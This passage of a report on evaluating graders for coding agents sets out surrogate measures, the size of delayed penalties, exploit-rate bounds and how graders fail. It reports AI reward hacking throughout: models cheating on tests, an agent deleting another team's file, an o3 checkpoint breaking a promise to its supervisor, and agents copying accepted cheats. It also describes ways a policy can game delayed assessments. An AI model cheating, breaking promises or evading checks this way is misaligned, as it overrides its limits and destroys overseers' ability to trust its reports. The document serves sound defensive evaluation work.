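Training on the index puts much more strain on the surrogacy assumption than comparing a few product versions does. Suppose that the only early measure is whether a patch gets through its first month without a bug report. In the old data, 80% of patches do, and these need 5 hours of maintenance on average, while the other 20% need 30. The average is

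0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 hours.

A policy trained on this index learns to suppress error messages, and 95% of its patches now get through the month without a report. The index predicts

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.25 hours.

But the additional 15% still contain bugs, which now take longer to find and cost 40 hours each. The real average is

0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 30 = 11.5 hours.

Among patches without an early report, those from the new policy cost more, so knowing which policy wrote a patch improves the prediction, and surrogacy no longer holds. The early measure has improved while the outcome has worsened, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

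Optimising only early results can also achieve little. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, choosing whom to treat by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

An evaluator can check whether a surrogate index still works under a new policy by comparing patches from the old and new policies that have the same early measures. If their later costs differ, the evaluator has to re-estimate the index or add a measure, such as whether the patch reports errors properly. The comparison requires real outcomes from the new policy, so the index can reduce the number of decisions that have to wait for outcomes, but the evaluator still has to collect a delayed sample.

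### How large a delayed penalty has to be

When an assessment covers only some outputs, a shortcut can pay off even if the penalty for it is larger than the gain. Suppose that a shortcut raises the provisional score by 0.2, that the evaluator later assesses 10% of outputs, and that the assessment catches 80% of the shortcuts it covers. With a penalty *L*, a shortcut loses 0.1 × 0.8 × *L* on average. To make it unprofitable, the penalty must exceed

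0.2 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.5,

which is more than twelve times the gain. Assessing half of the outputs would reduce the required penalty to 0.5. If half of the outcomes in the 10% sample went missing, it would rise to 5.

Large penalties make mistakes expensive. If the assessment also wrongly identifies 5% of honest outputs as shortcuts, honest work carries some of the risk too, and the penalty must exceed

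0.2 / (0.1 × (0.8 − 0.05)) ≈ 2.67.

The calculation suits someone who responds to average results, such as a company that sells an agent and gives refunds for bad patches. It can fail for a model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, because that method divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, a group might contain seven honest attempts that score 0.8 and one shortcut that scores 1.0, with any penalties already included in the scores. The shortcut's advantage is about +2.65. If the evaluator catches it and subtracts 2.5, its score falls to −1.5 and its advantage to about −2.65.

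A penalty of 250 would give exactly the same −2.65, because the standard deviation grows with it. The evaluator catches 8% of shortcuts, so the average advantage in such groups is

0.92 × 2.65 − 0.08 × 2.65 ≈ +2.2,

and training keeps reinforcing the shortcut whatever the penalty.

Leaving out the division solves this problem, but the model still receives an occasional large penalty and a small bonus the rest of the time, which makes learning erratic. It is better to use the delayed results to train the grader to recognise the shortcut. If the corrected grader recognises 80% of shortcuts on delivery, a deduction of slightly more than 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 on each one is enough on average without the division. With the division, groups like the one above would discourage the shortcut, because the grader catches it in more than half of those groups.

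### Late results and unclear causes

A developer may have replaced the model before the delayed results arrive. The studies of merged code that appeared in late 2026 mostly describe agents from the first half of 2025. Those results come too late to improve those agents, but the developer may still be using the same grader, or parts of it. If the grader has been accepting code that suppresses errors, correcting it helps with the next model.

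This reply has a limit, since a new model may make different mistakes. The evaluator should draw a new sample from each model and regrade some of its outputs as soon as the grader changes. For a product that changes every few weeks, it may also help to schedule one assessment after a month, as an early warning, and another after a year, to show how far to trust that warning.

It is also hard to tell what caused a later problem. A bug may come from the original patch, a later change built on it, or a new requirement. Even authorship is uncertain. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests attributed to agents. Agents had written all the substantive code in 67.1%, people and agents had both contributed in 21.8%, and people had written all of it in 6.2%. They could not classify the rest.

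Differences between projects are another complication. Xia and Miller found that agent code needed about 6% more maintenance for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. But projects that skip review more often may also differ in other ways, and the six characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

Random assignment removes much of this uncertainty. When two patches for the same request receive the same provisional score but only one suppresses errors, the developer can merge one at random and record which kind it was. Over many requests, a difference in later costs between the two kinds can't be due to the projects or their maintainers. The evaluator can correct a grader without knowing the cause of each bug, as long as the average effect is clear.

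### Missing outcomes and gaming

Some outcomes are never recorded because projects close, companies delete code, or people stop answering questions. In the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, only 75 of the 225 developers assigned to it submitted a valid solution. If difficult code made people more likely to give up, the recorded times would make that code look easier than it was.

Some incomplete outcomes are still informative. If a line of code is unchanged when a study ends, the researchers know that the line lasted at least that long. Survival analysis, which Xia and Miller used, as did Rahman's group, is a statistical method that uses this information. However, it assumes that the reason observation ended is unrelated to how soon the line would have changed. A project that closes because its code became unmanageable violates this assumption.

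Missing outcomes can leave the rate of bad patches uncertain. Suppose the evaluator follows 100 patches and learns the outcome of 60, of which 12 turned out badly. The rate is 20% among the known outcomes, but it could be anywhere from 12% to 52% among all 100, depending on the missing 40. Tracing ten randomly chosen missing cases, for example by asking the former maintainers, would narrow the range considerably. The evaluator should also compare the provisional scores of the missing patches with those of the rest, since a large difference suggests that outcomes are not missing at random.

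Finally, a policy can learn to exploit delayed measures. If the assessment always happens at 180 days, code that hides its errors for 200 days gets a good revised score. If the score depends on how few lines change, an agent can put everything in a new file that nobody wants to touch. An agent that also maintains the code can leave its own faulty lines alone. This is a realistic concern, because agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's data.

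Delay offers some protection, because a policy that gets feedback twice a year has far fewer chances to find a weakness in the assessment than one that gets it at every training step. This protection disappears if the developer trains on a surrogate index or a simulator, since both give feedback immediately. The evaluator can draw the assessment date at random from a range of several months to two years, so that the policy can't rely on hiding a problem until a particular day. At least one measure, such as the time programmers need to make a change chosen after the code is delivered, should never influence training. If the other measures improve and this one doesn't, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the assessment without producing better work.

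## Deciding whether a grader is fit for use

After enough rounds of attack and repair, a search finds no more exploits, and the evaluator has to decide what the grader is good enough for. That depends on how thorough the search was and how much damage a missed exploit could do.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose that experts check 300 independent outputs from a model and find no exploits. If a share *p* of the model's outputs were exploits, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

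*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is therefore about 1%, which matches the rule of thumb of 3/*n* for *n* outputs.

Outputs for the same task tend to share faults, which weakens the bound. Suppose the 300 outputs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The formula for the effective number of votes on a panel of judges also applies here, so each set of ten counts as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent outputs. The 30 sets together count as about 55, which raises the bound to about 5.5%.

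The bound also assumes that the reference standard recognises every exploit. If it recognises 60% of them, the true rate could be as high as 1% / 0.6 ≈ 1.7%. Long agent runs are especially hard to check. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 169 runs by research agents. The runs average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best of eight models at locating the cheats, with an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of about 65 out of 100. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so it doesn't rely on human inspection or model judges. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

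Even a sound bound on the exploit rate applies only to the source of the sampled outputs. An attacker who changes approach after every failure has no fixed success rate to estimate, and neither does a policy that changes during training. If one output in 10,000 is an exploit, a search of 300 outputs has a 3% chance of finding one, but a training run with 100,000 attempts would produce about ten even if the rate stayed the same. The rate may rise, because training reinforces each exploit that outscores the rest of its group.

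Harder tasks can also raise the rate of cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. A key finding, according to Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, was that models that behave well on the standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

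### What a report on a grader should state

Anyone who wants to rely on a grader needs to know how hard others have tried to break it. The table shows what a report on those attempts could contain, with invented entries for a grader of bug fixes.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader and intended use | Version 4 of the tests plus a model judge, for comparing agents without internet access |
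| Who attacked | Two outside engineers and an attacker model from a different company than the judge |
| Their knowledge and budget | All the tests and the judge's instructions, 40 hours of work, 5,000 scored attempts |
| Reference standard | Two maintainers per patch, who together accepted 45 of 50 known-good patches and rejected 38 of 40 known-bad ones |
| False-positive rate | The grader accepted 12 of 200 ordinary bad patches (6%) |
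| False-negative rate | The grader rejected 9 of 150 good patches (6%) |
| Repairs | Inputs now vary between timed runs, and two vague criteria have been split |
| Fresh attack after the repairs | A new attacker found no exploits in 300 independent attempts |
| Known weaknesses | The judge still accepts some tests that check nothing |

The attackers' knowledge and number of attempts matter because 20 failed attempts by someone who sees only the score are much weaker evidence that a grader is sound than 5,000 by someone who has read the tests. A standard list of attacks makes reports easier to compare. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and turns them into a checklist for designers.

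The report should also say who paid the attackers. A developer that attacks its own grader may stop too early, and an outside firm may want the developer's business. The security company Gray Swan, for example, sells private evaluations to AI developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

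How far to trust a pass depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the grader's two error rates. With the rates in the table, 6% of accepted patches are bad if half of all patches are bad. That share rises to more than half if 95% of all patches are bad.

### Why training needs a better grader than ranking

When a grader is used only to rank models, some of its errors cancel out. Suppose model A really solves 50% of tasks and model B 44%, and the grader accepts 5% of failed attempts from either. The scores are 52.5% and 46.8%, so the order is right and the gap is nearly right. But if the grader accepts 15% of B's failed attempts and none of A's, B scores 52.4% and A 50%, and the order is wrong. For ranking, the evaluator mainly has to check that the error rates are similar across models.

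This isn't enough for training, because the developer rewards individual outputs and the policy still learns from an error that is common to all models. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to fine-tune new models, which strengthened the habit. A slight preference for goblins would hardly have mattered in a comparison of two finished models.

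The damage may also spread beyond the graded task. In an Anthropic study that Rogero cites, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

A 1% bound on the exploit rate is much weaker evidence that a grader is fit for training than that it is fit for ranking. With eight attempts per group, an exploit rate of 1% would put at least one exploit in about 8% of groups. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, experts would have to check 30,000 outputs and find no exploits. Few evaluators can check that many, so a grader for training also needs a trial run and regular checks against the reference during the real run.

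A monitor that penalises cheating helps, but it is another grader that the policy can exploit. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that a monitor may work early in training and miss the cheating later. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the hacks. The developer removes these parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect. They used only small models and simple monitors, so the method is not yet a reason to accept a weaker grader for a large training run.

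### A passed test expires

A grader can become unfit for use even if nobody changes it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as an informative measure of coding ability after finding contamination and design faults. It advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

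Many of the broken tasks had tests that reject correct work. These faults matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution. A model that solves 27 of the other 90 fails 73 tasks, and the faulty ones account for 14% of its failures. A model that solves 85 of the 90 fails only 15 tasks, and the faulty ones account for two-thirds of its failures, so its score is a poor measure of what it still can't do.

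The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is suspiciously high, because the engineers in OpenAI's audit judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. Even if the model passed all of the 65.9% that were sound, it must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little were the main problem in only 9.4% of tasks. Some of the remaining passes may come from models that remembered or looked up the published solution, and the engineers may have been too strict about some tasks.

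Rogero reports that the company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That code may have been correct, but passing the tests no longer showed that the agent could write it. The exact percentage is uncertain because it relies on one model's judgement.

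An evaluator should repeat the attack when a new model, new tools or internet access could make an old exploit easier to reach, when someone publishes an exploit, or when the grader's scores rise much faster than the reference standard's. Keeping tasks private slows contamination, but a model can still exploit a weak grader on a task it has never seen.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

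| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. An average also doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others.

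Gray Swan counts more than exploits of the grader as cheating. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The UK's AI Security Institute counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by the institute's definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on cybersecurity tasks and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Comparing these figures with Gray Swan's can't show whether cheating has declined, because the models, tasks and definitions all differ.

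The wording of a task can change the result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", on a computer that had a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined "your ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five. With only five runs, the 95% upper bound is 45%, but the contrast with 20 out of 20 is clear. Some apparent cheating is thus a reasonable reading of vague instructions. Clear instructions don't always help, though. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero quotes, models cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% to 95% when the prompt discouraged it.

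Rogero's review is gloomier than the top of Gray Swan's table. It describes Claude Opus 4.6 attempting to cheat in about 80% of runs on an early version of one benchmark, and agents that looked for other routes when developers blocked one. Rogero selected notable incidents, so they show what models can do but not how often they do it. The review finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor and ImpossibleBench found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, while SpecBench found less cheating among stronger models.

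### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A low rate of cheating doesn't show whether a model is following the user's wishes or avoiding a penalty it expects from the grader. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives a way to tell these motives apart.

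The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on them. If *R* is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

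gap = *R*(grader wants it, leadership does not) − *R*(leadership wants it, grader does not).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method was applied to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

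| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The gap also grew for harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint had therefore not simply become more responsive to the documents.

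The paper measures only behaviour, but earlier work by two of its researchers found that explicit reasoning about the grader also increased during the same run. The evidence comes from one training run of an older model, mostly on short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

These results are consistent with Gray Swan's low rates. Gray Swan tests released models, which their developers have trained to behave well, whereas the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. A grader used in training has to resist exploits by unfinished checkpoints, and a low rate for the released model is weak evidence of how those checkpoints behave. The evaluator should search for exploits using outputs from the checkpoints the grader will be used to train.

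### What one accepted exploit can cost

A false positive can also affect agents that are not in training, if they see work that the grader has accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. The automatic grader accepted any program that passed the visible tests, including programs written to fit them.

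When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. If those rates held in a team of 16, about 14 of the other 15 agents would cheat after seeing one accepted cheat, compared with fewer than one if they had seen only honest work.

That comparison could exaggerate the effect, because cheats appear more often on problems where cheating is easy. Vaid therefore also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record directly. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence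 alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

Correcting the grader's verdict afterwards helped only partly. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The cheat was the only way to pass the faulty test, so agents could learn how to pass from even a rejected cheat. The effect may therefore be weaker on tasks that an honest solution can pass.

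Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its rate of copying would be 3.5%, but they covered only 14 problems with six runs each, so the real bound is higher. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. We don't know how often such a chain of copying starts in ordinary use.

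When agents build on each other's work, the evaluator should test them with an accepted exploit already in the record, because tests of single agents would miss most of its effect. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Honest warnings should also arrive before work is marked as accepted. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so when the record had marked the same cheat as accepted.
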